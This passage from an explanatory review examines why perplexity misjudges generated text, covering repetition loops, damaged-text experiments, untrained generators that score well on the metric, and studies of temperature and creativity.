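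HUSE is not an independent check on perplexity, because one of its two inputs is the average log-probability per token, from which perplexity is calculated. A method whose texts are much more probable than human text will get a low HUSE score even if readers like each text. The other input, human ratings, measures typicality rather than quality, so a strikingly original sentence could be rated low.

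Holtzman and colleagues also had to adjust the procedure, because nucleus and top-k sampling give many human texts a probability of zero. This made human texts trivially easy to distinguish from generated ones and pushed HUSE to almost 0. The team therefore mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in before generating the texts for this test. The scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.19 and 0.08 are for these slightly loosened sampling methods.

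### Close to human perplexity, not above it

Holtzman and colleagues wrote that the best method should produce text with "a perplexity *close to* that of the gold text", meaning the human text. People often misread the paper to mean that good writing has high perplexity. In the paper's table, nucleus sampling comes closest to the human text, with a difference of 0.75, compared with 1.44 for top-k 640 and 2.13 for temperature 0.9.

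Pure sampling, by contrast, produces text with almost twice the perplexity of human text. It gets stuck in loops least of all, but its output is often incoherent. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales contains the invented word "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird species.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the incoherence of purely sampled text to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together get more than they should. If the tail holds 5 per cent of the probability at every step, a 20-token sentence has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one tail token, and a 200-token passage almost certainly contains one. Each odd token then becomes part of the context for later predictions.

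Later work offers two explanations for the tail. John Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2022 that training on prediction causes it. A single zero probability can make held-out perplexity infinite, so a model gives every token a little probability, including tokens that make no sense. In 2024, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues attributed the tail to the models' design. The final layer computes scores for a huge vocabulary from far fewer numbers, so it can't set every token's probability independently, and some unsuitable tokens get too much. On both accounts, cutting off the tail corrects an error in the model.

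High perplexity is a poor detector of nonsense. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, took six-token spans that Pythia, an open base model, had generated with high confidence, and scored them again without the preceding text. Some spans then had very high perplexity, but even the highest-scoring ones were coherent.

Matching human perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, because perplexity is an average. A text that repeats itself for half its length at a surprisal of 0.10 nats per token and is gibberish for the other half at 4.93 has a perplexity of 12.37, almost the same as the human figure of 12.38. Holtzman and colleagues note that temperature sampling and top-k sampling can reach human perplexity if the temperature or k is high enough, but that the resulting texts have problems with coherence.

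### Decoding towards a target

If text can be too predictable or not predictable enough, a decoding method could aim for a chosen level. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, do this with feedback. The user sets a target for the average surprisal, and Mirostat adjusts the cutoff of top-k sampling after every token:

1. Estimate how steeply the model's next-token probabilities fall from the most likely token to the least likely.
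2. From this estimate and a running limit on surprisal, calculate how many tokens to keep.
3. Sample one of them and compare its surprisal with the target.
4. If the token was too predictable, raise the limit so that the next choice is wider. If it was too surprising, lower the limit.

Without such control, Basu and colleagues found that the surprisal of text from a small GPT-2 model could drift over 900 tokens. At low settings of k and the nucleus threshold, surprisal kept falling and the text became repetitive, which they call the boredom trap. At high settings, it kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. For a given model, the amount of repetition depended on the average surprisal and hardly at all on whether the text came from top-k, nucleus or temperature sampling. Repetition of whole sentences almost disappeared when average surprisal was above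 roughly 2.5 to 3 bits per token.

The researchers then asked 43 people to rate continuations of one prompt at four levels: 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits per token. Text at 3 bits, a perplexity of 8, got the best ratings for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half the raters thought a human wrote it. Elsewhere in the paper, a human continuation of a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing averages about 5.3 bits, a perplexity of 39. The best target for readers was therefore probably well below the human level, likely because a weak model's surprising words are often mistakes, while a person's usually carry information. The test used only one prompt and one small model, so it can't establish a general target.

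Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues based on their hypothesis about natural-sounding text, at each step prefers tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution. After "She opened the", in the earlier example, the entropy is 1.033. "Window" has a surprisal of 1.386 and "door" has 0.511, so "window" is closer. With a strict enough cutoff, the method would choose "window" and discard "door", even though it is the most probable word.

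Both methods avoid surprisal that is too low, but they can still produce dull text. At a target of 1.8 bits, Mirostat's own sample begins two paragraphs with "In early April" and uses nearly the same sentence three times.

### Why models copy themselves

The 2019 experiment showed that repetition makes further repetition more likely, but it did not show why. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sets out the two main explanations.

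One explanation for neural text degeneration is repetition in the training data. In 2023, Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on datasets with different amounts of repetition, and the models trained on more repetitive data produced more repetitive text. Preventing the models from attending to repeated words during training reduced the effect, which suggests that the data was a cause.

The other explanation is that repetition comes from mechanisms that form inside the trained network, particularly induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model repeat a character's name correctly, but it also keeps a loop going. The two explanations are compatible, since the amount of repetition in the training data affects whether induction heads form. Researchers have not compared a wide range of independently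 trained models on the same test, so their relative importance is still unclear.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, add a third cause, errors in learning. They study reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Suppose the training examples move on to the right next step 70 per cent of the time and restate something 30 per cent of the time. If a model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, its best prediction gives each of them 14 per cent. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30 per cent. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely option, so it restates, reaches the same decision point and restates again.

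Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained to find paths through simple graphs. With greedy decoding, it mostly alternated between the first two points and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When one in a thousand training examples was a pure loop, the model's probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Very little repetition in the training data may therefore be enough to produce the feedback.

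The same arithmetic can make text bland even when a model has learned the correct probabilities. A story might be set in any of 50 named towns, each with a probability of 1 per cent, while the phrase "a small town" has a probability of 20 per cent. The most probable choice is the vague phrase, even though half of the stories name a town.

### Degeneration in current models

Instruction-tuned models loop far less than GPT-2 did. Chen and Wang gave two of them, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, a set of prose-writing prompts at their developers' recommended settings. Qwen never looped, and Llama looped in 7 per cent of its texts. Prompts for structured output, such as tables, lists and logs, produced loops in 21 per cent of Qwen's texts and 16 per cent of Llama's.

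In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues found that verbatim repetition declined with model size but persisted in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. They had compressed both of these models to save memory, which tends to make repetition worse.

Severe looping has returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on 60 problems from a high-school mathematics contest, sampling 20 answers to each problem at every temperature. They counted an answer as a loop if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Another small model looped in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the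 larger model whose answers it was trained on. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger ones.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 tasks to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles. One open reasoning model looped on 62 per cent of them at a temperature of 0.6. Closed models from 2025 looped much less often at their default settings. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each looped on 5 to 7 per cent of the tasks, and neither looped on two standard sets of difficult questions. Since the tasks were arithmetic and logic, we can infer little from these rates about how often such models would loop in a story.

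Duan and colleagues also tracked two open models as they entered loops. The entropy of the next-token distribution fell to almost zero when the repetition began, so looping text still scores very well on perplexity. Reasoning models often repeated the same idea in different words before they repeated sentences exactly. A loop detector misses that earlier stage, as well as text that is merely bland.

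Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that Pythia's output on prompts about genetics became more repetitive at lower temperatures. The number of six-token spans in which Pythia gave every token a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 1,337 at a temperature of 0.7 to 8,787 at 0.2. This count exaggerates the change in the text because they used the temperature-adjusted probabilities. If only one other token is possible, a token needs an original probability of 0.82 to reach the 0.9 threshold at a temperature of 0.7, but only 0.61 at 0.2.

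Developers can suppress loops while a model generates text. Weidmann and colleagues tested a method called DRY, which lowers the probability of a token that would extend an exact copy of earlier text, by more as the copy gets longer. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the share of steps that extended a copy of at least four tokens fell from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent with DRY. They found no loss on mathematics problems in a 70-billion-parameter model, but Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in smaller models, because derivations legitimately reuse expressions.

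Perplexity gets worse when a text breaks out of a repetitive loop and starts to make progress again. Continuing the loop with a token of probability 0.99 adds 0.01 nats to the total surprisal, while breaking it with a token of probability 0.001 adds 6.9.

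## Experiments that lower perplexity by making text worse

Texts from different decoding methods differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference affected perplexity. A more direct test is to damage text of known quality in a known way and compare its perplexity before and after. If perplexity measured quality, the damaged text should have higher perplexity.

### Repeated endings and missing full stops

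Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages, averaging 87 tokens, from WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors rate as good or featured. Because all the passages came from well-edited articles, they expected fairly similar scores. They then imitated a model stuck in a loop by copying the last few tokens of each passage onto its end, up to twelve times.

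| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Standard deviation | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 411.99 | 3,546 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.39 | 1,333 | 70.17% |
| Last token repeated 12 times | 34.93 | 583 | 0.36% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.74 | 60 | 2.40% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 3 times | 14.43 | 8 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 3 | 0% |

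In the last row, about two-thirds of the average passage is a single phrase, and the score is about 85 times better than for the original text.

That factor exaggerates the effect, because a few passages with enormous scores dominate the starting average. Suppose 99 passages had a perplexity of 50 and one had 36,000. Their mean would be about 410 and their standard deviation about 3,580, close to the real figures. In the second row, repeating one token cut the average by over 40 per cent but raised the perplexity of seven passages in ten, so the typical passage probably started far below 412. The direction of the effect is still clear, since three copies of the last ten tokens did not raise any passage's score.

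Part of the skew comes from averaging perplexities instead of surprisals. If the 100 invented passages were equally long, averaging their surprisals and then taking the exponential would give a perplexity of about 53. Jiang and colleagues pool the surprisals, while *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of individual texts. The choice matters less in that paper, where every text has 1,024 tokens, than in a collection that mixes passages of 3 and 400 tokens.

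Short passages tended to score worse. Most of those under 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues also split some passages in two. A sentence about the emperor Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3 alone, the sentence after it had 187.9, and the two together had 60.6. The second sentence is easier to predict after the first, which establishes that the subject is Nero. When perplexity is used to compare a terse generator with a wordy one, the difference therefore partly reflects the length of their text.

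Deleting only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, in a version of the data without the filter for very short texts. Deleting all punctuation raised it to 690.2. A reader barely notices a missing full stop at the end of a passage, but the full stop is usually easy to predict, so including it lowers the average surprisal. For example, a ten-token sentence with a total surprisal of 40 nats, of which the full stop accounts for 0.1, has a perplexity of 54.6 with the full stop and about 84 without it. In a 200-token passage with the same average surprisal, the same deletion raises perplexity by only about 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues also saw the largest changes in short sentences.

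Repeating a phrase also makes the passage longer, and length alone lowers perplexity. The experiment did not separate the two effects, and it used only one scorer.

### Damage at a fixed length

Jiang and colleagues closed the first gap by making every text 1,024 tokens long. Besides copying one passage over and over, they built four other damaged collections from web text, and they scored them all with GPT-2 Large. The figures below come from their larger run, which used 1,024 texts per collection.

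| Collection | Perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged web texts | 14.91 | 5.436 |
| Half a text, then the same half again | 4.62 | 5.263 |
| One article with the names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.242 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| A mixture of repetitive and stitched texts | 11.37 | 5.441 |
| Unrelated fragments stitched together | 11.42 | 5.584 |

All five damaged collections have lower perplexity than the real texts. Length is constant, so it cannot explain the difference. The mixture is the hardest to detect with the usual pair of scores because its repetitive texts have too little token variety and its stitched texts have too much, so its average unigram entropy almost exactly matches that of the real texts.

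Sudden changes of subject in the stitched texts, such as a jump from Android development to professional football, did raise perplexity, but the choice of easy fragments hid the increase. Jiang and colleagues took the fragments from the 5 per cent of web texts that GPT-2 Large predicted best. When they stitched together randomly chosen fragments instead, the perplexity was 22.16, compared with 15.14 for the real texts in that run.

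Other kinds of damage raised perplexity, as they should. In texts of 128 tokens, replacing 13 tokens in the middle with tokens from another text raised it from 25.96 to 44.25, and shuffling four blocks of the text raised it to 49.65. Doubling the spaces between words, however, cut it to 14.31. Perplexity rises when damage breaks up the text, because the words after a break are hard to predict, but it wrongly falls when damage makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

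### Four generators that learned nothing

These weaknesses matter most for diffusion language models, because their developers rely on generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) gives the usual reason, that samples more predictable to GPT-2 Large tend to seem more fluent. It also reports unigram entropy, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

Franca and Tong tested whether these two scores together are enough. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they built four generators that need no training and don't use the scorer, only counts of common tokens or phrases from a training corpus. They compared 1,024 outputs from each with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The last column gives MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts matches a set of human texts, where 1 is best.

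| Source | Method | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | – | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Periodic | Cycles through the 400 commonest tokens in a fixed order | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | Draws 512 random tokens from the 5,000 commonest, then copies them | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | Joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 commonest | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
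| Top-k | Draws every token at random from the 64 commonest | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The Periodic generator produces the same list every time, starting with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". The comparison included twelve trained models, with perplexities from 19.3 to 110.5. Periodic had a lower, and therefore better, perplexity than eleven of them. Mirror beat seven, and random draws from 64 tokens beat two.

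The list is very hard to predict, but repeating it lowers the perplexity of the whole output. An output has 1,024 tokens, so a perplexity of 19.6 means a total surprisal of about 3,050 nats. If each token after the first cycle has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, the 624 repeated tokens add only about 31 nats. The first 400 tokens must then average about 7.5 nats each, so the list without its repetitions would have a perplexity of nearly 1,900.

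Shortening the cycle lowers perplexity because the unpredictable first pass through the list makes up less of the average. When Franca and Tong varied the length, Periodic reached perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far lower than real text. Its unigram entropies were between 5.18 and 5.64, within the range of the trained models. Those entropies imply cycles of roughly 180 to 280 tokens. On LM1B, a collection of short news texts, a cycle of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real news text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

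Unigram entropy does not detect this because it ignores the order of tokens and never compares one output with another. It is even higher for Periodic than for real text, because Periodic uses 400 tokens almost equally often, while real text uses a few words such as "the" and "of" far more often than others. Periodic's entropy is close to the natural logarithm of 400, or 5.99.

Self-BLEU, which compares the outputs with one another, detects Periodic, giving it the maximum score of 1.000. It misses Mirror, in which every text is 512 random tokens followed by the same 512 tokens. Mirror's Self-BLEU is 0.053, close to the 0.050 of real texts, and its unigram entropy is similar to that of the trained models.

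No developer would release a generator that produced these outputs, but they show that worthless text can have both good perplexity and good unigram entropy. They don't show whether this distorts comparisons between real models, which Franca and Tong tested by scoring those models again.

### Ranking trained models again

Franca and Tong ranked eleven published diffusion models and one ordinary left-to-right model, all of which generate text like OpenWebText. They averaged each model's ranks on six measures, including MAUVE, that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones.

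CoBit-M, a diffusion model, had the lowest perplexity, at 19.3, and the worst average rank of the twelve models. Its Self-BLEU was 0.545, about eleven times that of real text, so its outputs closely resembled one another. The left-to-right model had the best average rank, with a perplexity of 35.3, and RePlaid, another diffusion model, ranked second, with a perplexity of 70.6. Low perplexity did not always go with a poor rank, since Plaid had the second-lowest perplexity, at 20.7, and the third-best average rank. The six measures also ranked the models differently, and four models each came first on at least one.

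Diffusion models refine a text over an adjustable number of steps. More steps lowered the perplexity of text from CoBit-M and another diffusion model, ELF-B, but moved it further from real text on energy distance, one of the six measures. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF-B's texts repeated more of their own tokens.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar with their model ELF. At 1,024 steps, it had a perplexity of 7.30, half that of real text, but a MAUVE of only 0.006. Its 1,024 texts contained about 17,000 distinct word forms, compared with 44,000 in a real sample of similar size. Franca and Tong ran ELF-M, a version of the model, for only 64 steps and measured a perplexity of 22.0 and a MAUVE of 0.862. The number of steps probably explains the gap, but the two teams may have used different versions of the model.

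### What judges and readers preferred

Franca and Tong also had four language models judge the texts. The models read pairs of anonymous texts in both orders and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players based on whom they beat.

Three of the four judges placed every untrained generator below every trained model. Nvidia's open model Nemotron rated real text at 2,553, the trained models between 1,447 and 2,026, and Periodic last at 679. The fourth judge, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93 per cent of comparisons, almost always because it rated both texts as bad, so we can learn little from its ratings.

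Nine people then compared 35-word openings from the twelve trained models and from real text. The comparison excluded the untrained generators because their incoherence is obvious. With only 300 usable comparisons, the ratings support broad groupings at best. The readers ranked ELF-M and Plaid highest, slightly above real text, which suggests that 35-word openings reveal little about quality. CoBit-M, the model with the lowest perplexity, ranked ninth of the twelve.

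Apart from CoBit-M, though, perplexity did fairly well. Franca and Tong report that its rank correlation with Nemotron's ratings was 0.90 among the trained models, but 0.46 when they added the untrained generators. Their published figures imply a rank correlation of about 0.66 between low perplexity and the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for Nemotron. Without CoBit-M, perplexity's correlation with the human ratings would be about 0.89.

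Among models that don't exploit the score, deliberately or by accident, lower perplexity tends to go with more fluent sentences. Franca and Tong called the metric "unsound" in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the October version they call it unreliable, a word that fits these correlations better.

Like perplexity, a judge that reads one text or one pair at a time cannot detect when a model writes nearly the same thing every time. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models.

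### When a lower score does go with better text

Pynadath and colleagues showed that small temperature changes reorder the rankings, but they still defend perplexity if it is used more carefully. They propose running each model at many temperatures and plotting its perplexity against its unigram entropy. If one model has lower perplexity than another at every level of entropy, they argue, its output is closer to the scorer's distribution.

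The argument holds only if unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as the true entropy of their output. Pynadath and colleagues justify this by treating the variety of tokens within a text as an estimate of the variety at each position across texts. That estimate fails for Periodic, where each position always holds the same token, so the variety across texts is zero however varied the tokens within a text are. Periodic's shorter cycles still score within the range they suggest for comparison, about 5.2 to 5.7 nats, where most real web texts fall. However, they meant the method for trained models at ordinary settings, and they say that a better estimate of entropy could replace the one they use.

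In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) changed only how MDLM, a diffusion model from 2024, samples text. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 and drew the random numbers at 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision, which makes very unlikely tokens even rarer. With these settings, the model reached a perplexity of 41 in 64 steps, compared with 107 in 1,024 steps with the standard settings.

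This time the text did improve. Amin and colleagues had a language model read the outputs in groups of eight, score the quality of each, and sort them by whether they said different things. At 64 steps, quality rose from 4.69 to 5.00 out of 10 and diversity from 8.28 to 8.79. Both scores also rose at the other three step counts. All five judges they tried preferred the new settings on quality at every step count, though seven of those twenty differences were within the margin of error. Unigram entropy fell by about half a nat, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the new settings made the text less varied.

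Amin and colleagues then compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to produce text in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower in all eight comparisons, but the judge gave MDLM higher diversity scores in all eight and higher quality scores in seven, with a tie in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. The age of GPT-2 Large does not explain the disagreement, because the researchers got the same ranking when they computed perplexity with Qwen3-8B, which was released six years later. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model, so the size of the quality gap is uncertain.

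Their results may also explain why published perplexities for the same model differ so much. At 1,024 steps and a temperature of 1, MDLM had a perplexity of 107.1 with 64-bit random numbers and 42.5 with 32-bit ones. Franca and Tong report 110.5 for MDLM, and Jiang and colleagues report 42.25. The set-ups are not identical, but numerical precision is the most likely cause of this gap, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing models.

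*Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* notes that earlier flow models (close relatives of diffusion models) match left-to-right models on generative perplexity, but that their highly probable samples are not necessarily correct in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

### Watermarking and steering

In watermarking, which hides a signal in a text as Chang and Echizen did, a rise in perplexity can look like damage. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a way to hide a message such as a user's identity. At each step, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the next bit of the message determines which half gets a large bonus. Anyone with the key can later work out which half each token came from and recover the message.

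Janas and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate about 7,000 texts of 200 tokens with the watermark and about as many without it, then scored them with the much larger Gemma 4 31B. The median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it. They say they report perplexity "only because it is customary" in watermarking papers, and they cite Wang and colleagues' findings against it.

Perplexity rose because the bonus is meant to make the model choose less probable tokens. The watermarked texts showed no obvious loss of quality, and they had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition. When Gemma compared pairs of 200-token product reviews and social media posts, it picked the watermarked one as more believably human 53.7 per cent of the time and the other 43.4 per cent.

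That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Janas and colleagues used a different generator for it, Mistral 7B Instruct, and sampled the plain texts at a temperature of 0.6 but generated the watermarked ones greedily. The judge rated authenticity rather than writing quality, and it often described both texts as generic marketing copy. Still, a doubling of perplexity would normally suggest a serious loss of quality, and none of these tests found one.

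Steering means altering a model's internal activity while it writes, for instance to make it mention yoga. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested several steering methods on four models, using open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" Every method led to repetition when the steering was too strong. One continuation ended with the word "initially" eight times in a row, and another kept returning to "in the midst of the forest".

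Bhalla and colleagues measured the perplexity of these outputs and had a model rate their coherence, but the two measures did not agree. The researchers suspected that repetitive text was getting low perplexities despite being incoherent, and they set the perplexity results aside as not particularly meaningful. They did not test that explanation separately, but the repeated Wikipedia endings support it.

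Llama 3.1 8B supplied both the probabilities and the coherence ratings, so the disagreement between them does not come from using two models with different abilities. People also rated 100 outputs from each steered model without knowing Llama's ratings, and the two sets of ratings had correlations between 0.71 and 0.94. Bhalla and colleagues therefore got a usable measure of coherence by asking Llama to rate the text, but the probabilities it assigned to the text were a misleading measure.

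## Comparing texts written at low and high temperature

The effect of a higher temperature is harder to judge than obvious damage such as a repeated phrase, because it can make a story either fresher or incoherent. Researchers often use perplexity to judge it. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) uses perplexity to measure the quality of a diffusion model's text and concludes that high temperatures greatly reduce quality for small gains in variety. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) treats the perplexity of text generated at a temperature of 1.5 as evidence of an unacceptable drop in quality. But perplexity nearly always rises with temperature, so these comparisons would rate the higher-temperature text as worse whether or not it was.

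### A unanimous result

Parupudi had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 99 imaginative or philosophical prompts, such as "Describe the color blue to someone who is blind", once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.1. The low-temperature answer had the better (lower) self-perplexity for all 99 prompts. It also scored better for all 99 on a second measure, which Parupudi calls the Fluency Score. The published averages of that score are almost exactly the negative logarithm of perplexity, so it adds no independent evidence.

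This result was nearly certain in advance because of how temperature changes the probabilities. With the invented probabilities for "She opened the", a model at a temperature of 0.1 writes "door" more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the average surprisal is 0.511. At 1.1 it is 1.085. An answer made up of 100 such choices would average about 0.511 at 0.1, which is the lowest possible value, and usually between 0.93 and 1.24 at 1.1. The answer at 1.1 could match the other only if the model chose "door" all 100 times. Real answers contain many different contexts, so a reversal is possible, but a gap this wide makes one unlikely.

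Parupudi reports a confidence interval of 0 to 0 per cent for the share of prompts on which the higher-temperature answer scored better. The interval has no width because it comes from resampling the 99 results, none of which favoured the higher-temperature answer. By the usual rule for zero events in 99 trials, the true share could be as high as 3 per cent.

Nobody rated the answers, so we don't know which were better. Perplexity favored the low-temperature answer 99 to 0. That score would have been the same if readers had preferred the high-temperature answer for 70 prompts, making perplexity wrong 70 times, or if they had always preferred the low-temperature one.

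### The Confidence Score

Parupudi's objection to perplexity is that it uses only the probability of the chosen token and ignores the alternatives. A model may choose a token with a probability of 0.40 when the runner-up has 0.39, which is close to a guess, or when the runner-up has 0.10, which is a clear preference. Perplexity treats the two choices alike. Parupudi therefore proposes a Confidence Score for each token:

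Confidence Score = p(chosen token) × standard deviation of the three highest probabilities

The standard deviation is large when one token is much more probable than the alternatives. The score reaches its maximum of 0.471 when one token has all the probability. The score for a whole answer is the average of its token scores. A second version uses the lowest token score instead, to find the weakest point in the answer.

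The average Confidence Score was better for the high-temperature answer on 19 of the 99 prompts, and the weakest-point version of the score was better for it on 17. Parupudi concludes that the Confidence Score is significantly less biased against creative text than perplexity is.

The formula does not reliably do what Parupudi wants, even on the example that motivates it. If the third most likely token has a probability of 0.05 in both cases, the near tie (0.40, 0.39, 0.05) scores 0.065 and the clear preference (0.40, 0.10, 0.05) scores 0.062. The near tie looks slightly more confident because the standard deviation of three numbers is also large when two are high and one is low. In this example, the order is wrong whenever the third probability is below 0.09.

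The Confidence Score is also biased toward probable tokens. At any one step, the standard deviation is the same whichever token the model picks, so the most probable token always gets the best score. For "She opened the", the expected score falls from 0.112 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.080 at 1.5. The bias may be milder than perplexity's because the Confidence Score doesn't use a logarithm, so a single improbable token can lower an answer's score by no more than one perfectly confident token would have added.

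Even if the formula worked as intended, favouring the warm answer 19.2 per cent of the time would not show that it is a better measure. A coin toss would favour the warm answer about half the time, and so would do better on this test. A good measure would favour the warm answer as often as readers do, and on the same prompts. Parupudi acknowledges that the study used one model and that temperature was only a proxy for creativity, and planned a comparison with human ratings.

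### What readers thought

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, without top-k or nucleus sampling. About a third of the prompts were story openings, a third asked for unusual uses of an object, and a third asked for a vivid continuation of a scene. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity. Three people also ranked the responses to the first 150 prompts without knowing the temperatures.

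GPT-4o ranked the text written at temperature 1.5 last on 499 of the 500 prompts, and Gemini ranked it last on all 500. The human raters also ranked it last on nearly every prompt. The ranks for 0.3 and 0.8 were much closer. GPT-4o ranked the 0.8 text first on 293 prompts and the 0.3 text first on 217, counting ties for both, and each human rater's average ranks for the two differed by less than 0.05.

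Self-perplexity agreed with these rankings fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. This is evidence in its favour at temperature 1.5. But the three human raters were co-authors of the paper, and both people and models were instructed to penalise incoherence before anything else. When one of three texts is unreadable, a ranking made under that rule mostly identifies the unreadable text.

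The texts written at 1.5 were almost certainly unreadable. The researchers recorded the 200 most probable tokens at each step, and 88 per cent of the tokens that Llama chose at 1.5 were not among them. This can happen because a higher temperature slightly raises the probability of each unlikely token, and there are many such tokens. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the others' combined share rises to about 4 per cent at a temperature of 1.1 and to 68 per cent at 1.5.

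### How much a correlation of 0.76 means

With only three texts to rank, we can work out what the correlation measures. Perplexity rises with temperature, so it puts the texts in order of temperature, from 0.3 (best) to 0.8 to 1.5 (worst). The table compares this order with each possible ranking by a reader who always puts the 1.5 text last. The last column makes the same comparison for a measure that detects only the 1.5 text and ties the other two.

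| Reader's ranking, best first | Correlation with perplexity | Correlation with a detector of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| 0.8, then 0.3, then 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.866 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 tied, then 1.5 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

If readers split evenly over the two lower-temperature texts, perplexity averages 0.75. A measure that ranked the text written at temperature 1.5 last and ordered the other two at random would also average 0.75. The observed 0.76 is therefore about what we would expect if perplexity could separate the broken text from the readable ones but gave no information about which readable one was more creative.

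Parupudi and colleagues present a different feature as the best, with a correlation of 0.918 with the model judges and 0.870 with the people. It counts how many tokens the model needs to cover 90 per cent of its original probability, at the tenth of positions where the model is most certain. The average count was 1 in both lower-temperature texts, because any readable passage has places where only one token makes sense, such as the end of a familiar phrase. In the text generated at temperature 1.5, the context was so garbled that the model was unsure everywhere.

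The researchers acknowledge that the feature can't separate text written at temperature 0.3 from text written at 0.8. According to the table, a measure that only detects the temperature-1.5 text scores 0.866 when a reader separates the two cooler texts and 1 when the reader ties them. The human figure of 0.870 is almost exactly 0.866, and ties between the averaged model judges can account for the higher figure of 0.918. The feature's lead over perplexity could therefore come entirely from scoring texts as tied where perplexity ranks them arbitrarily. The researchers now suggest that reducing a response to one number, as the Confidence Score does, may be "too crude".

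### Does a higher temperature make a story more creative?

Both of Parupudi's studies vary temperature to vary creativity, which works only if creativity changes with temperature. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, by Max Peeperkorn and colleagues, tested this with readers. Llama 2 70B responded to the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2, choosing among the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Thirty-six people rated five stories each on five-point scales.

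Higher temperatures made stories slightly more novel and harder to follow. Novelty rose by about 0.31 points per unit of temperature and difficulty by about 0.24. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate, but the slopes are similar. Their labels are based on the share of variation that the whole statistical model explains, including differences between readers. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences held together.

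The study also compared the ratings with perplexity. Stories with higher perplexity got higher ratings for novelty, while perplexity had no clear relation to how hard a story was to follow. Grading these stories by perplexity would therefore have penalized novelty without reliably catching incoherence. However, readers judged novelty by comparison with the story that greedy decoding had produced, so a story with less predictable wording was likely to look newer. The study also used only one prompt, and readers agreed only moderately about novelty.

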